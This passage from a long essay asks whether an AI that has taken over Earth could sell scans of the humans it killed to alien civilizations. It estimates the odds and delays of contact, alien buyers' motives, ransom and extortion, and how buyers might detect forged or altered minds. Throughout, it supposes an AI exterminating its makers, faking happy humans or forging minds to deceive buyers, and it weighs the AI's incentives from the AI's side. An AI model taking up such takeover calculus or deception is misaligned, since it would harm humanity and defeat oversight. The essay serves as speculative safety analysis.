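A simple calculation shows how the number of civilizations translates into a wait. Hanson and colleagues count about 7 × 10⁷ galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, where a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years. Suppose that one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilization. There are then 70 of them per cubic gigaparsec, and a sphere around Earth has to be 1/70 of a cubic gigaparsec in volume before we should expect one other civilization inside it. The radius *r* of that sphere is

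*r* = (3 / (4π × 70))^(1/3) ≈ 0.15 gigaparsecs,

or about 490 million light years.

If both civilizations start today and expand at half the speed of light, the gap between them closes at the speed of light and their frontiers meet after 490 million years. Cosmic expansion adds about 10 million years. The AI's leading probes could see the first light from the other civilization after about 330 million years, and a greeting sent at that moment would reach the other frontier after about 440 million. Trading by signal would therefore bring the sale forward only slightly.

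The same calculation for other densities gives the following, using the standard constant dark energy:

| One expanding civilization per | Distance to the nearest | Frontiers meet after | Chance that any is within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million galaxies | 490 million light years | 500 million years | nearly 100% |
| 10 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion years | nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 2.3 billion | 2.5 billion years | nearly 100% |
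| 1 billion | 4.9 billion | 5.9 billion years | nearly 100% |
| 10 billion | 11 billion | 17 billion years | 98% |
| 100 billion | 23 billion | usually never | 32% |
| 1 trillion | 49 billion | usually never | 4% |

The last column is based on the number of galaxies within 16.5 billion light years, about 38 billion. If one galaxy in *N* produces an expanding civilization, the expected number in range is μ = 38 billion / *N*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−μ), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms.

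Civilizations would start at different times. One that began a billion years ago has already covered part of the distance, and one that begins in five billion years may find that the AI has taken its planet. The simulations by Hanson and colleagues account for these differences, and their results still agree well with the rough figures. If there is one civilization per 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, the nearest is 230 million to 1.5 billion light years away, much further than the fifty million light years of empty space mentioned in AI 2027.

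Apart from the effect of cosmic expansion, the wait for contact grows only with the cube root of how rare expanding civilizations are. The chance of contact stays close to 100% until they become rarer than about one per ten billion galaxies, then falls away within a few powers of ten. If an AI's uncertainty about their density spans many more powers of ten than that, it can estimate the chance of contact as roughly the probability that they are more common than this threshold.

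### The possibility that nobody else is there

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives reasons to think that we may well be the only civilization in our galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars, which seems to make aliens likely, and the absence of any sign of them. People usually discuss it using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilization stays detectable.

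Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying together a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues show with a toy example how misleading this can be. Suppose that nine factors determine the chance of a civilization at each star, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations. The chance of finding none would be around 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny. Using only the best guesses leaves out this possibility.

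They then did the same for the real factors. The rate of star formation is uncertain by only about a factor of ten either way. The rate at which life begins on a habitable planet is far more uncertain, because nobody knows which chance chemical events it requires. They gave this rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten and centred it on one origin of life per planet, a generous choice that works against their conclusion.

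"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates an average of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, because a few possibilities in which the galaxy is extremely crowded raise the average. It puts the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Drawing the factors of the Drake equation at random from other researchers' published values instead gives chances of 30% and 10%.

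"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates that our failure to detect any other civilization raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The low ends are based on radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered too little to tell us much. The high ends assume that civilizations tend to settle their galaxies, which would make the absence of settlers here strong evidence that there are few or no other civilizations.

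These figures don't directly give the chance of contact for an AI planning a sale. They concern civilizations that exist at about the present time, but the AI could also meet some that begin later. A civilization in the observable universe may also be too far away ever to meet, or may never expand. The more important difference between the two methods is that Hanson and colleagues assume there are many loud civilizations, by treating today as a typical starting date among them, while Sandberg and colleagues allow the density to be so low that there is nobody to meet in any region we could reach.

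### Were the steps hard?

The idea that humanity appears early and the expectation that aliens are rare both depend heavily on hard steps, which are very unlikely events in the evolution of intelligent life. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may not have been any. They examined five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. People think these were unlikely mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

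But an event can look unique without having been improbable. Other cases may have died out and left no trace. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early in the Earth's history, we would probably never have found out. Or whatever evolves first may take the available space and prevent the same thing from evolving again. Life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had started.

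Mills and colleagues offer another reason for the long wait before humans appeared. People need at least half as much oxygen as the air contains today, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need still more. If the Earth had to change before each step could happen, humans may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

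They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative does not require aliens to be common. For instance, few planets may start out with the size and chemistry needed to build up oxygen. Astronomers can test some of this. If the origin of life was a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have signs of life in their atmospheres.

This challenge affects the chance of contact in two opposing ways. With few or no hard steps, a longer-lived planet no longer has an enormous advantage, so humanity looks less early and there is less need for a deadline set by aliens. That weakens the case of Hanson and colleagues for neighbors within two billion light years. But easy steps also make civilizations more common, which makes it harder to explain why none has arrived. The most natural answers are that few civilizations expand or that suitable planets are rare, and either would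 make it harder for a seller to find a buyer.

### What to conclude from our own existence

The largest disagreement is over what people can infer from their own existence, not over biology. Suppose a fair coin decided whether the universe would contain ten civilizations like ours or a thousand, and we cannot see how many there are. How likely is it that there are a thousand?

Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. The crowded universe has a hundred times as many places for someone like us, so it is a hundred times as likely. The self-sampling assumption limits the pick to observers who actually exist. Both universes would have observers, so the odds stay even. But self-sampling also favors universes where our situation is typical. If most civilizations in the crowded universe arose trillions of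 years later around dim red stars, our being here now would count against it.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) applied the self-indication assumption to expanding civilizations, after Toby Ord asked how it would change Olson's earlier conclusions. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord 2021) extended this to how fast civilizations expand and the chance that one at our stage ever does.

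Cook compared the rival assumptions in a single model. It has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable and how many civilizations go on to expand. Cook started from three sets of assumptions about how easily civilizations arise and updated each on our date, the age and expected lifetime of our planet, and the absence of visible aliens. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe came out as follows:

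| Way of reasoning | Civilizations arise easily | Middle | Civilizations arise with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, among civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Self-sampling, among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice between the two assumptions thus matters much more than the choice of starting point. We should be nearly certain of having neighbors if we accept self-indication, but expect to have none if we accept self-sampling.

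The self-sampling result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly also use self-sampling. In their model, a deadline explains why we find ourselves so early. Cook's model has a simpler explanation, that planets around long-lived red stars cannot support advanced life, so the later civilizations that would make us look early never arise. Such planets orbit very close to their stars, so one side may always face the star, and flares may strip away the air. If we learned that these planets could support advanced life, self-sampling would favor the existence of neighbors too, so the disagreement depends partly on a question that astronomers may be able to answer.

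Both assumptions have problems. Self-indication implies that someone with no astronomical evidence can be practically certain of whichever theory contains more observers, which many people regard as absurd. Self-sampling requires deciding whom to count as a fellow observer, and there is no agreed way to do this. Self-indication also favors universes with a great many civilizations like ours, where the sky would be unlikely to look empty unless most of them failed to expand. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, only about 2.5% of them expand. That is bad for humanity's prospects, but an AI that did expand from Earth would still have many potential customers, because this world contains about 7,000 expanding civilizations in each region the size of the observable universe.

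An AI might not need to settle whether it has neighbors. Cook also considered people who treat their choice as a choice for all their copies throughout a very large universe, as logical decision theory recommends. Those who want to maximize total welfare should act as if they were almost certain to have neighbors, even if they started out doubting it, because crowded universes contain more copies of them and a good policy therefore succeeds more often there. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a paperclip maximizer that cares about the total number of paperclips everywhere. It would keep the scans because doing so produces more paperclips across all its copies, even if this copy never finds a buyer. Cook found that the conclusion can reverse if civilizations are likely enough to fight over everything when they meet, but in that case there would be no sale anyway.

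### The odds and the delay

On these figures, the chance that another civilization exists in the observable universe ranges from about 5%, under self-sampling with pessimistic assumptions about life, to over 99.9% under self-indication. Giving the two ways of reasoning equal weight, and using Cook's middle assumptions, puts it at a little over one half. The chance of contact must be somewhat lower, since some civilizations may be out of reach.

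The argument depends on the AI's own estimate, and the AI may know more than we do. A system able to scan every human brain could probably work out how easily life begins, and it might already know whether planets around red stars are habitable. It could still be unsure how to reason from its own existence. But it would put *p*₁ as low as one in a hundred only if it were very confident both that expanding civilizations are rarer than one in ten billion galaxies and that self-indication is wrong. I doubt that many AIs would be that confident, so this premise is unlikely to defeat the argument by itself.

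The delay is a more serious problem. If Hanson and colleagues are right, the AI would wait between 200 million and 2 billion years. In Cook's best-fitting world, other civilizations typically become visible from Earth after about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in twenty million. In a sparser world Cook describes, where about 150 civilizations are expanding in a region the size of the observable universe, the typical wait is 20 billion years. Even if expanding civilizations were a thousand times as common as in the worked example, the nearest would be about 49 million light years away, and the AI would have to keep its files for some 50 million years before anyone arrived to trade for them. An AI that values paperclips even slightly less for each year of delay would have almost no reason to keep the files.

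## Why an alien civilization might pay for human minds

An alien civilization that controls a million galaxies can make almost anything it wants, including minds, so it would pay for human minds only if they gave it something it could not produce itself. If it merely wants more happy people in the universe, for example, it can design them. It might pay because it cares about those particular individuals, or because it could learn from them how life and societies developed on Earth, which it would otherwise have to guess.

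### Compassion for people who have died

In 2022, Soares raised the possibility that friendly aliens might buy stored human minds out of compassion. He compared these aliens with humans who manage to build a friendly AI and later come across an AI that wiped out the species that made it. Those humans might buy the dead species' stored minds and give the minds a small part of human territory to live in.

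Compassion of this kind is concern for real individuals, which is narrower than a general wish for things to go well. A civilization that cared only about total welfare would always create new minds instead of buying stored ones, because both need the same energy to run but only the stored ones have a purchase price. A civilization would pay for stored minds out of compassion only if it thought that people who once lived have a claim on it that merely possible people lack.

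Some thoughtful civilizations would disagree. In a 2023 online debate between Soares and Christiano about whether an AI might be kind to people, another participant expected that, after enough reflection, he would give no special consideration to minds alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, however, Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone takes so few.

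A compassionate buyer would pay for a scan only if it also regarded the scan as the person. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that aliens who value physical continuity would have a reason to pay to keep human bodies alive, but would not be satisfied by rescued mind-states. Compassion also may not grow in proportion to the number of people saved. Another reader argued that nobody can give a fixed amount of attention to each of arbitrarily many people, so a button that saves a million people is worth practically as much as one that saves a billion. Such a buyer would want real individuals, but might need only a sample of them.

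Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, suggests that some aliens might be our relatives. Microbes from one planet may have seeded several others, so distant civilizations could share our ancestry and might resent an AI that had exterminated us. This is a weak reason to expect a buyer, because humans are much more closely related to yeast than they would be to such aliens, and they feel no duty to rescue yeast. Rocks carrying microbes would also be more likely to spread life within one galaxy than across the hundreds of millions of light years that probably separate expanding civilizations.

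### Curiosity and collecting

A buyer with no concern for humans might still learn something from them. Chakrabarti points out that humanity is a real example of an advanced species that evolved, so it provides data about other such species. An AI that expects to meet more of these species would want to know how they fight, bargain and build machines.

A buyer studying humanity would need a sample of minds at most. A random sample of ten thousand people is enough to estimate the share with any given trait to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, and this is almost equally true for a population of a million or eight billion. For many questions the buyer would not need minds at all, since the AI could send it libraries, genomes and a history of the takeover. The buyer would also learn less from each additional species. The hundredth destroyed civilization might still contain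 surprises, but studying it would hardly change the buyer's forecast for the next one.

A curious buyer might want many people rather than a handful of geniuses. Chakrabarti thinks that only a few humans produce extraordinary ideas and works, but that most of the others sustain the civilization that makes these possible. A buyer who wanted to watch a human culture in operation might therefore need millions of people.

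A collector of art or historical relics would insist on authentic minds, but probably wouldn't need all of them. Soares imagined humans finding a part of the universe overrun by something that looks vaguely like life but clearly has no feelings. He suggested that they might preserve a little of it in museums and clear away the rest. Aliens might treat human minds the same way. The eight-billionth mind would be worth buying only to a collector who wanted a complete set, and there is no particular reason to expect aliens to want that.

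### Rewarding AIs that keep their makers

A civilization might also pay because it wants AIs everywhere to treat their makers well. It would then be rewarding the AI selling the minds for how it treated humans, and the minds would serve mainly as evidence of that treatment.

Miller and Turchin have proposed a rule of this kind for the warning they want to broadcast into space. They would ask aliens to treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well, and promise that humanity will do the same for any AI the aliens create. They hope this would give a misaligned AI a practical reason to preserve humanity and provide people with decent lives. Even if no aliens received the message, it would enter the AI's training data and might make the AI take the existence of evolved aliens more seriously.

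One critic replied that older civilizations could already be watching Earth and telling the others, so a broadcast would be unnecessary. A defender compared the broadcast to shouting through an open window that a man called Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether police are outside, but you hope Jack will reconsider.

Once an AI has taken over, humanity can no longer reward aliens who follow the rule for Earth's sake. The promise therefore works only among civilizations bound by something like the mutual insurance that Greenblatt described.

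A more general argument starts from the AI's own interests and requires no message. The AI cannot know whether other civilizations exist, where they are or how they reason. If they eventually learned that it had exterminated its makers, they might take it for a ruthless maximizer and shut it out of coalitions and agreements to share resources. Sparing people also keeps the AI's options open, as Turchin argued about preserving information, and takes a tiny share of the resources it will eventually control. The AI should therefore spare its makers as a hedge if it sees a non-negligible chance of meeting a civilization that would judge it this way. The argument holds even if no aliens exist. If other AIs reason in the same way, sparing one's makers could become a norm, with penalties for those who break it.

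How much weight an AI gives to this depends on its decision theory:

- An AI that considers only the effects of its acts would spare people for as long as it expected something in return, such as peaceful relations or protection from retaliation.
- Under evidential decision theory, an AI might spare people because doing so would be good news about its future relations with others. It could also conclude that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, and treat killing its makers as the better news.
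- The incentive is strongest under logical decision theory, because the AI's choice then also settles how similar AIs elsewhere treat their makers. An AI that would rather live among cooperative neighbors has a reason to be one.

Chakrabarti adds that an AI may want others to respect its property, and that respecting human property would be evidence that it is reliable. It will also have to create agents, which may drift away from its goals because its supervision cannot travel faster than light. A norm against eliminating one's creator would then protect the AI from them.

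Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. If so, they would not need to judge each other by how they had treated their makers. The usual reply is that inspection is dangerous when neither party knows which is more advanced. An AI that lets another inspect its mind may expose weaknesses, and a clever enough partner might display a mind that only looks honest. An AI can present living humans as evidence of its trustworthiness without exposing its own mind.

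The easier it is for an AI to keep humans, the less doing so proves, just as a small donation proves little about a billionaire. An AI might also find it easier to fake happy humans than to look after real ones, or it might force real ones to pretend to be happy. Aliens who knew this would stop treating happy humans as evidence. It is also unclear whether aliens would care how an AI treats humans. Governments sometimes quarrel over animals, as Australia has with Japan over whaling, but they rarely put the animals' welfare first. And an AI may well decide that people who could build a second superintelligence, or side with its rivals, are more dangerous to it than a bad reputation.

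Stored minds are much weaker evidence of good conduct than living people, because the AI killed the people and kept the files, which shows foresight at best. Chakrabarti warns that aliens may be able to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors or recent re-creations of an exterminated civilization, and may trust the AI less if they are re-creations. A reward policy could still include some payment for files, as Matolcsi's terms do. The files would then need to be of real individuals, preferably everyone, and come with evidence of how the AI had treated those individuals.

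### How many of the aliens would care

If most civilizations lose control to their own AIs, most of those an AI from Earth meets will be as indifferent to humans as it is. Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* warns that we may be unable to predict or control a superintelligence's goals, which would make contact with an alien one even more dangerous than people think. A misaligned alien AI might still buy information about humans, but it would have no reason of its own to rescue them.

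In another 2022 essay, written with Rob Bensinger's help, Soares gave rough estimates, which he called unstable and off-the-cuff, of what other civilizations might be like. His wild guess was that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If humanity never built superintelligence, he gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower it, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that humanity would keep control of its part of the universe. On these figures, if humanity were overpowered, the chance that a misaligned AI did it would be about three in eight.

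Soares then estimated how good the future would be, averaged over all three cases. Converted to percentages, his odds were 3% for a strong utopia, 15% for a weak utopia, 21% for a "pretty good" outcome, 15% for a mediocre future with conscious beings in it and 42% for a mediocre one without any. He gave 3% to a weak dystopia and practically nothing to a strong one. These estimates are about whole regions of space rather than how aliens would treat a small collection of human minds, but they suggest he expects much more indifference than cruelty.

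He also tentatively guessed that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. In his account, humans came to care about strangers because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, could not calculate what each favor was worth to them, and became powerful before natural selection had time to narrow their concern again. He thought other species may lack this combination of circumstances. A buyer that is not conscious may also not see why human feelings matter. He thought it two or three times as likely that few advanced species are conscious as that many are, although he gave a one in four chance that his whole picture of consciousness contained huge mistakes.

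Christiano was more optimistic about kindness. He summarized Yudkowsky's view as perhaps a 5% chance that aliens are nice, based on about ten features of human history that helped make people kind. Christiano replied that if ten things each add some kindness, other species will probably have their own such things. The total of many independent contributions also tends to vary less between species than a result that depends on one lucky accident. Humans are the only case we can observe, and he was confident that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. At least one participant in the debate raised their estimate for aliens above 5% after reading this.

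The seller does not need the average alien to be kind, because it may have many potential customers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* episode, Hanson expects each expanding civilization to hear about, and even meet, thousands of others. If a share *f* of them would pay, and whether one would pay is independent of whether the others would, the chance that at least one of *N* would pay is

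1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Suppose that 5% of the civilizations that keep control of their AI would buy human minds out of kindness, and that no runaway AI would. The chance of finding a buyer is then as follows:

| Share of civilizations that keep control | 1 party met | 10 met | 100 met | 1,000 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, as Soares guessed | 3% | 29% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| One in a thousand | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

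The table is too optimistic where it approaches 100%, because the aliens' attitudes are not independent. If kindness toward strangers was a fluke of human evolution, a thousand alien species may be no more likely to include a buyer than one. If an AI thinks it equally likely that 5% of the parties would pay and that none would, its estimated chance of a sale cannot exceed one half, however many parties it meets. Greenblatt still considered it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival. Even if alignment is very hard, some aliens may be more competent than we are, and some AIs may care a little.

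The AI also doesn't have to meet the compassionate civilization itself. As Greenblatt noted, that civilization could trade with someone the AI trades with. An indifferent neighbor might buy the files to resell them, and would want whatever its own customer wanted, which for a compassionate customer would be the real individuals. Resale extends the market over a larger region, but someone at the end of the chain still has to want human minds for some reason other than resale. Each intermediary also takes a share of the price and adds to the delay.

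### What else a kind civilization could buy

Even a kind civilization might have better uses for its resources. Soares asked of possible benefactors, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" He was writing about distant simulators, whereas a buyer at the border would at least be offered humans specifically. But it could still use the same stars for its own population or for other destroyed species.

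A commenter on "Notes on fatalities from AI takeover" explained why caring slightly about something might lead to spending nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and has no desire for variety, spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, a civilization that cares a little about humans and much more about something else may never buy any.

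Diminishing returns would change this. Suppose that a civilization with resources *R* spends *x* on its favorite project and *y* on rescuing others, and values the result at

(1 − *ε*) × log *x* + *ε* × log *y*,

where *ε* is the weight it gives to rescue. It then does best by setting *y* = *εR*. If *ε* is one in a billion, it spends a billionth of its resources on rescue. If the value of each project grew in direct proportion to the resources spent on it, the same civilization would spend nothing.

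Greenblatt thought his argument worked without diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant actually being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, which he considered a natural motive. People often leave others in peace without asking whether their atoms could be put to better use. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behavior, but thought it a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. The objection is therefore stronger against a buyer that is itself a runaway AI than against one that evolved.

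Soares questioned whether returns diminish even for humans. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. A reader answered that two rooms with a trillion people each are virtually the same as one room with two trillion. They were discussing trades of half a universe, and much less is at stake here. A civilization with a million galaxies of a hundred billion stars each owns 10¹⁷ stars. If it spent a billionth of them on rescuing the victims of runaway AIs, and a thousand destroyed species were on offer, it could spend 100,000 stars on each species. If it spent only a trillionth, it could still spend 100 on each. The seller would take part of this, but the rest could support a great many people.

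A more serious competing use for the money may be something very similar to a rescue. Soares accepted that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings who understood friendship. He argued that even the smallest budget for a cause can disappear if a slightly better option is available. Aliens who wanted to help humanity might prefer to create improved humans, which would require only a sample of minds or a good description. If humans would choose as Soares did about fish, their example supports the hope of a rescue less clearly than it first seems to.

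### Purchase or ransom

Soares thinks that a decent civilization should sometimes pay for the lives of others. He imagined ant-like aliens who are about to annihilate a weaker species inside their own territory. Humans as strong as the aliens should buy that species' safety, because a war over it would be wasteful. The victims in that example are still alive, whereas an AI selling scans of people it has killed would be paid after the killing. Other AIs may learn from this that they can kill their makers and still sell the scans.

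It helps to separate two choices the AI makes, whether to kill people and whether to scan them first. Let *L* be what it expects to receive for a living population, *S* what it expects for stored minds, and *G* what it saves by killing people and keeping only the files. It has a reason to keep them alive if

*L* − *S* > *G*.

Raising the price of stored minds weakens an AI's incentive to spare living people, unless the price of living people rises by the same amount. A buyer can preserve that incentive by paying considerably more for survivors than for stored minds. Matolcsi's terms do this, because he would pay eight planets more for living humans than for uploads, and the AI gives up only one planet by sparing humanity.

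Such a price list affects only an AI that foresees it at the time of the takeover, perhaps hundreds of millions of years before anyone pays. If AIs cannot predict what aliens will pay for, the aliens' policy cannot encourage murder, but it also gives AIs no reason to make the scans. A buyer who believes that AIs stored minds because they expected to sell them must also accept that its prices influence whether AIs kill.

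If an AI would have killed people anyway, payment for scans gives it a reason to preserve their minds. A buyer might still refuse on principle, leaving those people dead in order to discourage AIs elsewhere from killing their makers. Refusing would make sense only if those AIs would spare their makers when they had no prospect of a sale, and most of the reasons for killing everyone, such as energy, speed and security, have nothing to do with a sale.

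Soares's account of threats gives a way to tell a sale from extortion. He defines a threat as a commitment to harm someone, using one's own resources, to make them do what one wants. An AI that says it will delete its files unless someone pays is not making a threat, because storing the files uses resources and the AI would have no reason to keep them without a buyer. An AI that demands payment not to torture the stored people is making a threat, because running them takes energy and the AI gains nothing from their pain except the payment. Soares expects sophisticated agents to refuse such demands.

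Paying per person would give the seller an incentive to manufacture new people, or slightly altered copies of existing ones, and offer those as well. A fixed sum for the original population would remove this incentive.

### Buyers who would do harm

An AI that sells human minds to the highest bidder may sell to a cruel one. Greenblatt mentions that the AI itself, or another system that pays it, might use humans to make threats, which he expects would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He considers this unlikely but possible, and finds it unclear why anyone would bother with such a powerless group.

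A civilization that enjoyed cruelty would have little reason to buy human minds, because it could make its own victims for free. An extortionist would need people whom someone else cared about, and a compassionate civilization would pay most to protect the real individuals. The same compassion that makes a rescue possible would make the stored minds useful as hostages, unless compassionate civilizations reliably refuse to pay.

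Refusing to pay may be hard when the cruelty looks sincere. Soares pointed out that an agent could alter its own mind so that it really would carry out its threats, then hide the alteration. Others might claim that they evolved to be cruel and weren't doing it for payment. He suspected that an advanced AI would refuse in these cases too, since anyone who made exceptions would lose most of what they owned if such aliens were common. A compassionate civilization would presumably also have to refuse, leaving some of the victims to suffer.

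Experimenters may be a more likely danger than sadists. A buyer interested in how humans behave could run the same person thousands of times under different conditions without considering what the person felt. Soares expects futures that are bad overall to be fairly rare, but a civilization can be decent to its own members and still keep laboratory animals. The experimenter would not have to outbid a rescuer, because files can be copied and the AI could sell to both. A rescuer who wanted the only copy would have to pay extra for a promise that the AI had kept no others.

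Even well-meaning buyers might do harm. In the debate with Christiano, Soares worried that a being with a little kindness might grant people's wishes before they had the wisdom to use them, and that only the most careful people would end up alive and well. Christiano answered that someone who is trying to help, and sees that the people hate what is happening, would normally try something else. An alien buyer could find out what the minds wanted by running a few of them and asking.

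## How a buyer could check the goods and complete the exchange

If the seller is an AI that exterminated its makers, a buyer that wants real individuals can't rely on its claims alone. The buyer has to check whether each file contains a working mind, whether that person ever lived, whether the record is complete and unaltered, and whether other copies exist. Hardly anyone seems to have written about how aliens would do this. The relevant results come from cryptography, economics and the theory of computation. Researchers in those fields had human customers and ordinary computers in mind, so applying their results to a sale of stored minds is an extrapolation.

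| Question | What the buyer can learn from the file | What requires other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a working mind? | Whether it runs, and whether it is built like a brain | Whether it has experiences |
| Did this person live? | Whether the memories are plausible and fit those in other files | Whether the events took place |
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Obvious gaps and contradictions | What the scanner recorded and what the AI has changed since |
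| Are there other copies? | Nothing | The contents of every memory store the AI has ever controlled |

The buyer can run a file and talk to the person, but conversation alone proves little. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that we should assume aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw this assumption for anything designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. To the buyer, humans are the aliens, so the same assumption applies unless the seller may have built something that only talks like a human. The buyer should therefore check that the file describes a brain, with cells and connections that could have grown from human DNA.

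Checking that the record is faithful is harder. In a personal note on mind uploading, Grey suggests giving a living person an implant that sends everything they sense to the simulated mind, then comparing how the two behave. This is impossible if the scan destroys the brain, because the original person is no longer alive. The AI could run the test on a few people before killing them, but it could fake the results as well as the record.

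### Invented and reconstructed people

A superintelligence could invent people outright, or rebuild real ones from their letters, recordings, photographs and DNA. Reconstructions would be harder to expose as fakes, because most of what the buyer could check would be true. But they would contain a lot of guesswork. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 70 years produces about 400 million words, which would take up half a gigabyte at ten bits per word. Storing five bits for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections would take about 60 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Much of this detail may not matter to who the person is, but the AI would still have to make up every private thought and memory that nobody recorded. A buyer who had never met the person would find these inventions hard to detect.

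An AI that already has real scans gains little by forging more, unless the buyer pays per person. An AI that skipped the scanning to save time has more reason to forge. It can put off forging until a buyer appears, whereas it would have had to scan the brains before destroying them. A kind buyer who ran the forgeries would create billions of new people, all grieving for families that never existed.

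*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* discusses the similar problem of proving that living humans are well treated, and states that it has no strong answer. It suggests only that an AI with nothing to hide would want to make its good treatment of them obvious, and might welcome observers or create durable records. An AI planning to sell stored minds would have the same incentive to collect evidence while it still could.

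### Memories that fit together

A whole population's memories are harder to fake than one person's. If each of eight billion people knows 150 others, there are 600 billion pairs of acquaintances, and each pair should remember some of the same events and disagree about them in the way people do. The buyer can also use these shared memories to check that the collection is complete, since anyone missing from the files will still appear in the memories of relatives and colleagues. If the AI had clumsily edited one person's memories, the buyer could detect it by comparing them with other people's.

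This check works badly on a small random sample. Among ten thousand people chosen at random from eight billion, we should expect only about one pair who know each other. An AI keeping only ten thousand people would do better to keep a whole town.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett describes the principle behind this kind of evidence. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal contain the same genome, with the same accidents of evolution, because both inherited it from a common source. Two newspaper dispensers in one city have matching contents because both received copies of the same newspaper. Likewise, if two people remember the same rainstorm at the same wedding, the obvious explanation is that both were there.

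But the common source does not have to be a real event. Bennett notes that smashing a piece of glass with a hammer instantly produces a vast number of matching surfaces. Similarly, an AI could write one fictional history and derive everyone's memories from it. Agreement among the files would rule out people invented one at a time, but not a population invented together. How much such agreement protects the buyer depends on how much work it takes to invent a convincing population.

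### Logical depth

Bennett's *Logical depth and physical complexity* (1988), whose abstract appears in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), introduced logical depth as a measure of this kind of work. Unlike a perfect crystal or a random string of digits, which seem trivial, the human body contains internal evidence of a long and complicated history. Logical depth measures the length of that history in steps of computation.

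An object can be described as a string of bits, which many different computer programs could print. *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains that Bennett treats each of these programs as a possible history of the object, and considers shorter programs more plausible because they assume less. The object's depth is roughly how long the most plausible programs take to run. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because the shortest program simply contains the whole list and copies it out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the only short program known for them has to calculate pi and throw away the first million digits, but nobody has proved that there is no quicker way.

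Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, defines an object as *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Each unnecessary bit is like a coin toss that has to come out right by luck, so with 100 bits of significance, a quick origin for the object is about as believable as 100 tails in a row, or one chance in 10³⁰.

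Depth also obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law, under which a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. A human brain is the product of billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of culture. If those histories have no shortcut, an AI that starts with nothing has to do a comparable amount of computing to produce a convincing brain.

But an AI from Earth that has kept one real brain, some genomes and a library already has most of the depth it needs, and might be able to produce a billion varied fakes quickly. Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile broth. Adding one bacterium greatly increases the depth of the flask's contents, but the billions of descendants that soon fill it add very little more. The buyer's protection therefore depends on the depth of the forgery relative to everything the AI already has, and that could be small.

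Depth also doesn't distinguish a real history from a simulated one. Bennett imagined rerunning the Earth's history with the random-looking output of a deterministic formula in place of every chance event. The creatures in this world would be about as deep as real ones. An AI could therefore pass any test of depth by simulating a civilization in full. But if minds have experiences when they are run, the people in that simulation would really have lived, and a compassionate buyer might want to rescue them too.

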